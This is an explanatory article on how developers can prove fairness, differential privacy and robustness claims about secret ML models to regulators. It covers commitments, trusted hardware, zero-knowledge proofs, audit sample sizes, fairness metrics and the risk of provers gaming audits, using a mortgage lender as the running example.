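# How to Demonstrate the Robustness, Privacy and Fairness of a Machine Learning Model to Third Parties at Reasonable Cost

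## What it means to prove something about a model to an outsider

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights fitted to data during training. Whoever builds or runs the model can inspect the weights and the data, but regulators, customers and the people whose records were used in training usually cannot. These outsiders may have good reason to ask whether the model treats groups alike, keeps those records private and gives stable answers when an input changes slightly. Property attestation refers to technical mechanisms that answer such questions with evidence while keeping the weights and the data secret. The prover is the party that makes a claim about a model, usually its developer or operator, and the verifier is the party it must convince. A precisely stated claim is called a property, and it may concern the model, its training data, its training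 process or a single output.

A mortgage lender might use a model to approve or refuse applications. Its regulator would want to know that approval rates do not differ too much between groups, that nobody can work out from the model whose files it was trained on, and that a trivial change to an application does not reverse the decision. But the weights are a trade secret and the files describe real borrowers. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, 2026) describes how US banks handle this: they send validation reports and back-testing results, fairly often with the weights and validation data, to examiners or outside validators. According to the paper, this takes about three months, a model in production can degrade faster than that, and each new recipient is another place from which weights or customer records can leak.

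The lender may also have to show which model it is running, since evidence that a model is fair is of little use if a different model scores the applicants. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) works through an example in which an auditor must establish that a financial institution's credit scores come from the declared, approved model.

### Why disclosure, certifiers and model cards fall short

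If the lender published its training data, random seed and final weights, anyone could rerun the training and compare the result, as Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) observe in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. This would be convincing, but it would reveal what the lender has to protect. Publishing only the training data is not enough, because a dishonest prover can show one dataset and train on another. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, therefore want a proof of what the dataset contains to come with a proof that the model was trained on that dataset.

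Alternatively, the lender could send the model to a certifier that both sides trust. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, offers a tool for this, in which a developer submits a model and the certifier computes a metric and signs the result. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, point out that such a certificate covers only what the certifier can compute from what it receives. The certifier cannot vouch for a dataset that the lender may not disclose, for the use of a privacy-preserving training method, or for the origin of a particular decision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues add that the certifier needs strong security, people who understand model training in depth, and access to trade secrets, and that often no candidate is acceptable to both sides.

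The cheapest option is a model card, a short document in which the developer lists a model's intended use, training data and test scores. The verifier has to take the developer's word for every figure in it.

### The three properties

Local robustness concerns one input at a time. Let $f(x)$ be the scores that the model gives to the possible outcomes for an application $x$; the prediction is the outcome with the highest score. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives the usual definition, which with $r$ for the permitted size of change reads:

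$$\text{for all } x':\quad \|x'-x\|_p \le r \;\Rightarrow\; \arg\max f(x') = \arg\max f(x)$$

The symbol $\|\cdot\|_p$ denotes a measure of distance. With $p=\infty$, the most common choice in this work, every feature may move by up to $r$ at once. If the lender scales all features to run from 0 to 1 and sets $r = 0.01$, the statement covers every application whose income, debt and property value each differ from the original by at most one percent of their range. There are infinitely many of these, so testing alone cannot establish the property. Exact verification is also computationally hard. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is NP-complete for networks of ReLUs, the standard piecewise-linear units. Most current methods are therefore incomplete, meaning they certify some of the inputs on which the model is robust and are inconclusive on others.

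Robust accuracy is easier to obtain and much weaker. The tester picks an attack $A$, a program that searches near each test input for a change that makes the model err, and counts the survivors among $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{RA}_A(r) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f \text{ predicts } y_i \text{ on } x_i, \text{ and } A \text{ finds no error within } r \text{ of } x_i \,\}$$

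*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) points out that when a model survives an attack, no adversarial example has turned up yet, and nobody knows whether one will. Usage varies, but in *Lipschitz Thinking* "robust accuracy" means the true share of test inputs on which the model is right and stays right under every permitted change. "Certified robust accuracy" is a lower bound on that share because it counts only the inputs that have a certificate. An attack score on the same test set is an upper bound. So a lender that reports 90% against a weak attack has shown only that the true figure is at most 90%, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

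Differential privacy (DP) limits how much any one person's record can influence what training produces. Write $M$ for a randomised training procedure, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ by the addition or removal of one record. In the form that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) uses, $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible models,

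$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, and that training without Ms Jones's file would produce a model with some telltale feature with probability 1%. With her file, that probability can rise to at most about 2.7%, so someone who sees the finished model learns little about whether she ever applied. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows, because at $\varepsilon = 10$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 22,000. A regulator therefore learns almost nothing from a statement that training "used differential privacy" without giving $\varepsilon$. Buyers have no consistent way to interpret the guarantees vendors offer, and for roughly this reason NIST, the US standards agency, issued guidelines for evaluating them in 2025.

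The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups, $a$ and $b$, in the rate at which the model gives a stated outcome, here approval:

$$\mathrm{gap} = \bigl|\Pr[\text{approve}\mid a] - \Pr[\text{approve}\mid b]\bigr|$$

A model that approves 62% of one group and 55% of the other has an approval gap of 0.07. To make this a property that can be proved, the parties agree on a threshold $\theta$ and a dataset, and the prover shows that the gap on that dataset is at most $\theta$. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) states its guarantee in this form for a secret model and a public threshold. The choice of dataset matters because, as *FairZK* (2025) warns, a small gap on one set of applicants may not hold for the next.

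A claim that a model is robust, private or fair is informative only alongside a statement about its accuracy. A lender's model that refuses every applicant would satisfy all three definitions perfectly, because its decision never changes, a procedure that ignores its data cannot leak them, and both groups' approval rates are zero.

Robustness and fairness can be tested on a finished model without knowing how it was trained. Given the weights, a test set and enough computing power, anyone can calculate the parity gap or run an attack, and for some inputs can certify robustness. Differential privacy (DP), by contrast, is a property of the training procedure. Its definition compares the distributions of models that the procedure would produce on two datasets, and a finished model is a single draw from one of them. Training with DP and training without it could in principle produce identical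 weights, so the weights alone cannot prove that the training was private. *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning* (2023) reports no known way to check a trained model for DP.

Attacks on a model can still expose a false privacy claim. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) explains that a mathematical proof about the algorithm gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, while an audit gives an empirical lower bound. An audit can therefore refute a privacy claim by finding leakage above the promised level, but it cannot prove the claim. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that queries alone cannot verify a DP guarantee against a trainer determined to cheat. To verify this property, the lender needs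 evidence about the training run itself.

### The tools

Nearly all the mechanisms that could help the lender combine a handful of tools from cryptography and computer hardware.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and if the hash function is secure, nobody can feasibly construct two different files with the same fingerprint. The lender can therefore identify a model exactly in one line of a report, without attaching the model.

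A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents a way to prove how a tree-based model was trained, relies on the two standard requirements that a commitment bind the prover to one value and hide that value from the verifier. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the prover can publish hashes of the data and weights. If the secret is short and guessable, as a loan file may be, the prover should add a random string before hashing. Otherwise an outsider could hash every plausible file and look for a match.

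To create a digital signature, the owner signs a message with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody without the secret key can forge one. A valid signature shows who signed the message and that it has not changed since. It does not show that the message is true, so the claims in a developer's signed model card are still self-reported.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and the machine's owner. Intel's SGX does this for individual programs and its newer TDX for whole virtual machines, and NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor has a comparable mode. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program produced a result. The hardware hashes the program's code when it loads. After the program has run, for instance to calculate the parity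 gap of the lender's model, the processor signs a report that ties the result to the hash. The regulator checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has certified and compares the hash with that of a measuring program it has examined. If both checks pass, it concludes that this program produced the result. The regulator never sees the weights but has to trust the chip and its maker. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) excludes physical attacks on the hardware and side channels (leaks through timing and similar traces) from its security model. Both are real concerns, and Uddin and colleagues recall the Foreshadow and Plundervolt attacks on SGX.

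A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The statement gives the output of a function $F(x,w)$, where $x$ is public and $w$ is secret. For the lender, $w$ would hold the weights, $x$ might hold a test set and a commitment to the weights, and $F$ would check the weights against the commitment and calculate the gap. The prover publishes the output and the proof. An honest prover can always make the verifier accept, and a prover with a false claim succeeds only with negligible probability. The verifier must trust mathematical assumptions and the correctness of the software, but not a chip maker. However, the prover must rewrite $F$ as equations over a finite set of whole numbers, in which even ordinary division needs a workaround. The most common modern kind, the zk-SNARK, yields a short proof that the prover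 sends once and anyone can check later.

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) allows several parties to compute a result from inputs that they keep from one another. One standard method splits each number into shares that look random. To hide 42, the lender might give one server 77 and another 65. The shares add up to 142, which leaves a remainder of 42 when divided by 100, but neither share alone reveals anything about the hidden number. The servers add numbers by adding their shares and multiply them by also exchanging messages. By repeating these steps, they can train an entire model. The 2023 protocol by Duddu and colleagues uses two servers run by separate companies, and the inputs stay secret only if the companies do not pool their shares.

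### What "efficient" can mean

Papers on all these tools describe them as efficient, but the word often refers to different things. Prover time, spent generating a proof, can differ enormously from verifier time, spent checking it. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues proved a training step of an image classifier on a single image, generating the proof took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. A regulator checking the proof would consider the system fast, but the lender would not, because it has to generate proofs for a whole training run.

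With protected hardware, producing the evidence can take very little time. In *Machine Learning Property Attestations using TEEs*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier inside an SGX environment. Starting the environment took 36.5 seconds, training took 514 seconds, and producing the signed evidence took about 5 milliseconds. Overhead figures depend on the baseline, though. Chantasantitam and colleagues define efficiency as low overhead compared with the same job already running in protected hardware. That is a fair comparison for a company that already works that way, but it understates the overhead for one that would have to move.

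An MPC protocol is interactive, so the parties must be online together, and in the schemes that Duddu and colleagues reviewed for *Laminator*, the prover has to retrain the model for each new verifier. The network traffic can also be prohibitive. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues roughly estimate that training an eight-layer network under MPC, with protection against cheating participants, could move up to 5 petabytes and cost $450,000 in network fees. With a zk-SNARK or a signed hardware report, the prover produces the evidence once, and any number of regulators, customers and applicants can check it. Chantasantitam and colleagues make this a requirement of their design, in which another party, the initiator, requests the evidence and passes it on so that the eventual verifier never has to contact the prover.

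The last cost is the engineering work required to support a new property or a new kind of model, which benchmark tables rarely show. Adding a fairness metric may take an afternoon in a TEE, because the code inside it is ordinary code, but it can be a research project with zero-knowledge proofs. Uddin and colleagues found that their proof software needed custom work to represent gradient-boosted trees, a popular model type for tabular data such as loan files. *ZKBoost* is devoted entirely to proving the training of one family of these models.

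These distinctions lie behind the four requirements by which recent work judges a mechanism:

- Efficient: producing the evidence adds little to the cost of the computation it describes.
- Scalable: the mechanism copes with many provers and many verifiers.
- Versatile: it supports many properties, and a new one takes little effort.
- Secure: a dishonest prover cannot produce evidence for a false claim.

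*Laminator* lists the first three, and *PAL*M* adds the fourth explicitly. The 2023 paper by Duddu and colleagues had a different set: confidentiality, efficiency, resistance to a dishonest prover, and effectiveness, meaning low rates of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims. Effectiveness probably dropped out because the later systems sign the result of an exact computation, whereas one of the 2023 methods relied on inferences about the training data from the model's weights, which could be wrong. Confidentiality remains as important as before, because it is the reason the lender has a problem, and a mechanism that fails to provide it is useless however well it does on the other four.

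### From trusted computers to trusted models

The idea of attesting a property is about twenty years older than its use for machine learning. In the early 2000s an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, specified a tamper-resistant chip called the Trusted Platform Module. As a computer starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before running it and stores the result in the chip. For example, the firmware hashes the boot loader, and the boot loader hashes the operating system. When a remote party sends a challenge, the chip signs the stored values together with the challenge, and the remote party compares the values with a list of configurations it considers safe.

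*Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM, 2004) called this binary attestation and objected that it disclosed everything that ran on the machine, required the verifier to know every acceptable combination of software, and tied acceptance to particular vendors' products. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) made much the same case. Sadeghi and Stüble feared that content providers would use the mechanism to shut out Linux, and they noted that a routine security patch could lock users out of their own data. Both papers proposed that a computer should prove the properties the verifier cares about, such as strict separation between programs, without revealing its exact configuration. A trusted intermediary would translate the configuration into those properties. Vivek Haldar and colleagues had put forward "semantic remote attestation"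 with a similar aim, and *Property-based Remote Attestation* (Bechtold, 2005) compared the two approaches.

The weak point was working out which properties a given configuration has, which Sadeghi and Stüble conceded was difficult in practice and perhaps impossible. This is easier in machine learning, since a short program can run on the model directly and compute a parity gap or a test accuracy. However, the later lists of requirements omit some of the older concerns. For example, Sadeghi and Stüble wanted a way to revoke trust in broken hardware, which the later lists leave out even though the later systems rely on hardware just as heavily.

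Duddu and colleagues applied the idea to machine learning in 2023, starting with the narrow question of whether a developer can prove, without showing its training data, that the data contained, say, the required proportion of women. *Laminator* extended the approach to training, evaluation and individual predictions by running each inside SGX. *PAL*M* applied it to large language models in 2026, using Intel TDX and an H100, with less than 11% overhead for common operations.

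Duddu's slides, *“Meta Concerns” in Building Trustworthy ML Systems*, group attestation with two other questions that arise when a model must meet several demands at once. The first is how a defence affects risks it was not meant to address. For example, adversarial training hardens a model against altered inputs but may make it easier to tell whose records were in the training data. The second is whether a developer can combine several defences without one undoing another. Duddu's doctoral thesis, *Deployment Concerns in Machine Learning Systems*, connects all three by counting whether the developer deployed its defences and accounted for how they interact among the claims that need verification. Adding a defence can also make the lender's existing evidence out of date. If the lender measures the parity gap, obtains signed evidence and then retrains with differential privacy, the new weights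 have a new hash, and the evidence describes a model no longer in use.

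## Stating the claim so that it can be checked

The mortgage lender must write down the claim it wants to prove before it picks a mechanism. "Our model is fair, private and robust" is too vague for any computation to show it to be true or false. Checkable claims come in three kinds: a score measured on a named dataset, a bound that holds for every input in a region, and a statement about how the model was trained.

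### Three kinds of claim

An example of a measured score is "Among the 20,000 applications in this file, the model's approval rates for groups *a* and *b* differ by 0.04." This claim has no margin of error because it concerns only those 20,000 applications. Whether it is a good guide to next month's applicants depends on how the applications got into the file, which can't be determined from the score.

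A bound might read "No change of up to one percent of each feature's range alters the decision on Ms Jones's application." Nobody can weaken such a claim by choosing test data cleverly. But it does not establish whether the decision was right, what a two percent change would do, or how the model behaves on applications without such a certificate.

For privacy, the lender needs a training claim, such as "We produced this model by running differentially private training with $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$ on this dataset." This claim implies nothing about accuracy or approval rates. It also takes the dataset as given, which matters because differential privacy is defined for records rather than people. If the dataset contains ten copies of Ms Jones's file, her protection is weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$ suggests, even though the lender ran the training exactly as described.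 *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) points out this gap in a published method for proving private training.

### What the statement has to fix

Whatever its kind, a claim needs the following details before a verifier can check it:

- Model: a hash of, or commitment to, the weights, together with any preprocessing and the cut-off that turns a score into an approval.
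- Data: a hash of the dataset, who collected it, from which population and over what period. For a bound, the region takes the place of the dataset.
- Metric: the formula, the groups it compares and the model output it applies to.
- Threshold: the largest value that still counts as a pass.
- Error tolerance: how far the estimate may be off, and how often.
- Date: when the measurement took place and when the claim lapses.

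A lender could then write, "On 1 December 2026, the approval rates of the model with hash H for groups *a* and *b* differed by at most 0.05 among applicants in our lending area, with 95% confidence, based on the sample with hash K."

It is easy to underestimate how much depends on the model's identity. Suppose a regulator queries the model on 1,000 applications and is satisfied, and the lender then deploys another model that gives the same 1,000 answers. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much the demographic parity gap can grow in this situation. Let $N$ be the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if reversed, namely the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other. Let $B$ be the number of cases the regulator examines and $s_{\max}$ the size of the larger group. Even if the regulator picks its cases as well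 as possible, the lender can increase the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s_{\max}}$$

With 10,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 62% and 55%, $N$ is 3,800 rejections in the first group plus 5,500 approvals in the second, or 9,300. After an audit of 1,000 cases, the gap in approval rates can still grow by 0.83, from 0.07 to 0.90. This assumes a model flexible enough to memorise arbitrary answers. The logistic regressions and neural networks that Verma and colleagues tried stayed below the theoretical maximum. A commitment to the model removes the room for manipulation that a larger audit would only reduce, provided that someone can also check that the committed model makes the live decisions.

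*The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Yadav, 2025) recommends commitments for this reason. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand et al., 2024) goes further by tying together the training data, the model and each prediction. Its system, Arc, gives an applicant a short cryptographic receipt with the decision. If she asks for an audit months later, she can use the receipt to check that the audit uses the original data and model. Without this link, the parties could alter what they submit, deliberately or by accident, and the audit would correctly analyse data or a model that did not produce her decision.

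### Settling the fairness metric first

The parties should agree on the metric before measuring anything. A lender that computes six metrics and reports only the one it passes has shown very little, and the metrics can disagree sharply. If a model approves 10% of group *a* and 5% of group *b*, the demographic parity gap is only 0.05, yet members of group *b* are half as likely to get a loan. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) notes that many rules instead use the ratio of the two rates, often with a minimum of 0.8. This model's ratio is 0.5, so it would fail by a wide margin.

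Other metrics compare errors. Suppose the lender refuses everyone whom the model expects to default. For each group, let $p$ be the base rate, meaning the share of applicants who would default. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused applicants who really would have defaulted. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of reliable payers whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of defaulters whom it approves. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the four quantities always satisfy

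$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Rightful refusals make up a share $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ of the group and a fraction PPV of all refusals, so wrongful refusals make up $p(1-\mathrm{FNR})(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ of the group. Dividing this by $1-p$, the share who would repay, gives the FPR.

If 30% of one group and 20% of the other are future defaulters, and the model has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both, the formula gives an FPR of about 17% in the first group and 10% in the second. A refused applicant is equally likely to be a future defaulter in either group, but a reliable payer is much more likely to be refused in the first. The approval rates also differ, at 70% and 80%. The lender could equalise the false positive rates only by letting the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

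Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found a much higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones, and the developer replied that the tool's predictive values were equal for the two groups. Both claims were right. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal predictive values could not also have equal error rates.

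Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores. Their first condition is calibration, which means that in each group about 20% of the people with a score of 20% default, and likewise for every other score. The other two conditions are that defaulters have the same average score in both groups, and that repayers do too. All three can hold together only if both groups default at the same rate or the model predicts perfectly. A model that nearly satisfies all three must be close to one of those two cases. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states a version of the result for loan repayment.

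*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) observes that the impossibility applies to a single output, and partly avoids it by asking for calibration of the scores but equal error rates for the decisions based on them. A lender could pursue both goals, so the claim has to specify whether the metric applies to the score or to the decision.

The choice of metric depends on what harm a mistake does and who suffers it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false positive rates for detention, and calibration for a score that a physician interprets. In lending, the lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it cannot fully measure its error rates. The demographic parity gap is convenient to prove because it is calculated from the decisions, without repayment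 data. But Kleinberg and colleagues consider equal average scores across groups often neither feasible nor desirable in risk assessment, and a regulator may well decide that a metric that ignores repayment is wrong for credit.

### How many applicants the claim needs

If the claim is about future applicants and the evidence is a sample, the statement needs a margin of error. Let $n_a$ and $n_b$ be the numbers of sampled applicants in the two groups and $p_a$ and $p_b$ their approval rates. For reasonably large random samples, the 95% margin on the gap is

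$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_a(1-p_a)}{n_a}+\frac{p_b(1-p_b)}{n_b}}$$

The margin $m$ is widest when approval rates are near 0.5. At those rates, it is about 0.044 with 1,000 people per group. Equal groups each need $n = 1.96^2 \times 0.5 / m^2$ people, so a margin of 0.01 takes about 19,200 per group, and halving the margin quadruples the sample whatever the approval rates.

| Sampled from group *a* | Sampled from group *b* | 95% margin on the gap |
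|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.044 |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0.101 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.098 |
| 19,200 | 19,200 | 0.010 |

The smaller group in the sample limits how precise the estimate can be. With only 100 people from group *b*, adding tens of thousands from group *a* barely improves it, so the sample should not simply mirror the applicant pool. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of the metric within it. For approval rates of 62% and 55%, this means drawing close to half the sample from each group, even if group *b* makes up a twentieth of all applicants.

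Suppose the lender measures those two rates on 1,000 people per group and the agreed threshold is 0.10. The measured gap of 0.07 is below the threshold, but the margin of error is 0.043, so the true gap could plausibly be 0.11. If the claim is that the gap is at most 0.10, the whole confidence interval should lie below 0.10, which would take roughly 2,100 people per group with the same measured gap.

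A regulator trying to catch an unfair model faces a different calculation. It wants a high chance of raising the alarm when the true gap $\tau$ exceeds the tolerated gap $\theta$. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the formula that Singh and colleagues give for the total sample is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\dfrac{p_a(1-p_a)}{q}+\dfrac{p_b(1-p_b)}{1-q}\right)}{(\tau-\theta)^2}$$

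where $q$ is the share of the sample that comes from group *a*. To detect a true gap of 0.07 when the tolerance is 0.05, with approval rates near 0.5 and equal groups, the regulator needs about 19,600 people in all. Error-rate metrics can need more. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to test for a difference in true positive rates as for a parity gap.

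An audit of this type presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, so a small sample works in the lender's favour. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for such a test to detect a disparity. If a model refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine people in a group of ten before the disparity is statistically significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 people, even if the model refuses every one of them. The problem gets worse when a regulator looks at combinations such as sex and ethnicity, because each combination covers fewer people. When a group is too small for the test to detect a disparity, a finding of "no significant disparity" reflects only the sample size. The paper's method switches from the normal approximation to a Bayesian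 estimate when fewer than 30 people in either group have a given outcome, which gives a more trustworthy interval but not a narrower one.

### When the prover chooses the test data

These calculations assume random sampling. They account for chance error but not for a prover that selects the sample, so even a correct computation can be badly misleading. Researchers use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair.

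Lafargue and colleagues studied a setting in which a company gives an auditor a subset of its data, and a supervisory authority with access to the full dataset checks whether the subset is representative. They constructed subsets that looked fair and recorded the highest approval ratio that passed all seven of their statistical tests. On one US census dataset with a true ratio of 0.67, a subset a tenth of the size of the full data could show 0.95. On a bank fraud dataset, the ratio rose from 0.35 to 1.00, partly because positive outcomes were so rare that changing a few cases was enough. On an employment dataset, however, it rose only from 0.30 to 0.37 before the subset failed a test. Doubling the subset to a fifth of the data lowered the bank fraud ratio to 0.80 and the census ratio to 0.84, but both would still meet a minimum of 0.8. A verifier without access to the full data could not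 run these tests.

A prover that knows the test set in advance can also make a bad model pass, even if it did not choose the test set. Luck and colleagues trained models that scored over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data from the same population. They also trained models with a parity gap near 0 in the audit and near 1 afterwards. A cryptographic proof would have certified these models, and a proof of honest training would not have exposed them, because the training was honest and the problem was in the training data. Common statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit data did not reliably detect the problem.

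Luck and colleagues then examined nine published certification schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six rely on data that the prover supplies, and the other three allow public test sets. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves a score on a particular dataset, which readers may mistake for a claim about the population.

In an audit by queries, the prover can leave its model unchanged and give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) examines whether an auditor can detect this by comparing the answers with what it already knows about the task. If the prover knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can pick answers that are both plausible and fair, so public reference data offer no protection. Private labelled data help, because answers altered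 to look fair disagree with the true labels more often. However, provers in the experiments could still hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. As the auditor's sample grew to 5,000, the difference they could hide fell to zero in only one of four settings, where the task was easy and honest models made few mistakes. Loan default is hard to predict, so a lender's dishonest answers would probably be hard to tell from ordinary errors. These results are for the worst case, in which the prover recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering.

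### Remedies

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to hold the test data and keep them secret. A regulator could collect applications from the lender's area of operation, and it would not need to know who repaid to measure a parity gap. In most schemes, however, the prover sees the data during the audit. If the regulator reuses the same data to test the lender's next model, the lender may have fitted that model to them. Luck and colleagues found that their method of manipulating accuracy and fairness worked even when only a small part of the test set was known in advance.

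Alternatively, a trusted body such as a statistics office could certify a dataset and sign its hash. The signature shows where the data came from, and many verifiers can rely on it. Certification does not stop the lender from studying the data beforehand, so a certified public benchmark is a poor basis for a claim about future applicants. It is more useful for training data, which the lender has to know anyway. Luck and colleagues suggest having each person sign their own record, which would prevent duplicates from undermining a privacy claim, but they leave an efficient design to future work.

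Luck and colleagues' main proposal is that the lender commits to its model before the regulator draws a random sample, then proves the model's score on that sample. Because the lender commits first, it cannot have fitted the model to the sample, and ordinary statistics apply even if the lender is dishonest. Suppose the parties agree on a maximum error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 2 percentage points. With 10,000 fresh cases, the regulator accepts a measured error of up to 7%, and a model whose true error exceeds 9% passes with probability below 0.001. The regulator needs 40,000 cases to halve the tolerance. The same method works for demographic parity, but not readily for differential privacy, where the evidence concerns training data that the lender has to choose itself.

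This is the strongest of the sampling remedies for the lender's parity gap, and it needs no new cryptography. It does require fresh, representative applications every time the lender retrains. If only the lender has suitable data, the regulator should at least select the sample from it. Lafargue and colleagues similarly advise auditors to avoid letting the company choose the subset and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more samples.

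A bound that needs no dataset avoids the problem. *FairZK* uses such a bound for group fairness, and local robustness certificates use one for individual decisions. However, the bound is only an upper limit on the model's actual gap, which may be far smaller. An acceptable model can therefore fail to meet the threshold because its bound is too loose.

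## What queries and training records can show

A verifier can examine the finished model, re-run a sample of the training steps from a log, or attack the model and measure what it leaks. These methods provide the cheapest evidence for a property and require neither protected hardware nor a zero-knowledge proof, but they are much better at exposing false claims than at confirming true ones.

### Inferring the training data from the weights

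Suppose the regulator wants to know whether women made up about half of the lender's training data, but the lender will not show its files. A model's weights contain traces of such proportions, and attackers can use these traces to infer the proportions, a technique called property inference. Duddu and colleagues used this attack to provide evidence in their work on attesting training data.

The regulator first collects its own data from the same population. From these data it draws many datasets with known shares of women and trains a "shadow model" on each. It then trains a classifier to predict from a model's weights whether the training data had the required share. Finally, it applies the classifier to the lender's model. The classifier needs only the first layer of weights, where earlier research had found the clearest traces of the training data's makeup. The training data stay private,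 but the lender has to hand over its weights. Duddu and colleagues consider this reasonable because a buyer will get the weights anyway and a regulator can be trusted not to misuse them.

They tested the method on hand X-rays, a citation network and two versions of a census dataset. Exact proportions were often too hard to tell apart, so for most values the classifier also accepted the neighbouring ones. For example, a requirement of 50% women was met by anything from 40% to 60%. The table gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate when wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. Random guessing would score 0.50. The last column shows how often the classifier accepted models that a dishonest prover had altered to fool it, after the verifier had trained the classifier to resist such changes.

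| Dataset | Property | Equal error rate | Altered models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation network | Average number of links per paper | 0.00–0.19 | 0.00 |
| Hand X-rays | Share of female patients | 0.02–0.25 | 0.00–0.25 |
| Census | Share of women | 0.00–0.41 | 0.00–0.35 |
| Census | Share of white people | 0.00–0.42 | 0.00–0.35 |

The ranges are wide because the result depends on which proportion the verifier requires. The classifier always recognised census models trained only on women or only on men, but it was close to guessing for models trained on balanced data, which a regulator would usually ask for.

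The prover can try to fool the classifier by adding small, calculated changes to the first layer and retraining the other layers to recover the lost accuracy. This worked every time on the citation network and in most of the X-ray settings before the verifier hardened its classifier. Hardening stopped the attack on the citation network, but the classifier still accepted up to 35% of the altered models on the census data.

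Training 1,000 shadow models took 50 minutes to 3 hours on one A100 graphics processor, and training ten classifiers took 6 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes. The verifier does this training once per required value and can then check any number of provers. The cryptographic alternative, in which two servers repeat the training on secret shares of the data, makes no such errors but took 18 to 35 minutes and moved 229 to 1,438 GB of data for each model.

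Duddu and colleagues therefore combine the classifier with the cryptographic check. In one version, the verifier sets the classifier to accept at most 5% of bad models, and rejected provers can appeal to the cryptographic check. In the other, the verifier sets it to wrongly reject 5% of good models and runs the cryptographic check on a random sample of the accepted ones. The saving depends on how accurate the classifier is. With wrongful acceptances capped at 5%, it accepted only 13% of the census models whose training data really was about half women, so 87% of honest provers would have to appeal. Appeals also don't catch the bad models that the classifier accepts, because only rejected provers appeal.

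### Re-running part of the training

A log of the training run gives more direct evidence. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that the prover save the weights every $k$ steps and note which records each step used, a hash of those records, and settings such as the learning rate. The prover encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can publish a timestamped signature.

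To check the log, the verifier first tests whether the starting weights look like random initial values. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own log. Otherwise a thief could take a finished model, train it for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky random initialization. For each pass through the data, the verifier then picks the $Q$ intervals in which the weights changed most, repeats the training steps in those intervals and compares the results with the next saved weights. Jia and colleagues chose the largest changes because honest training usually proceeds in small ones, so a large change may be a sign of forgery.

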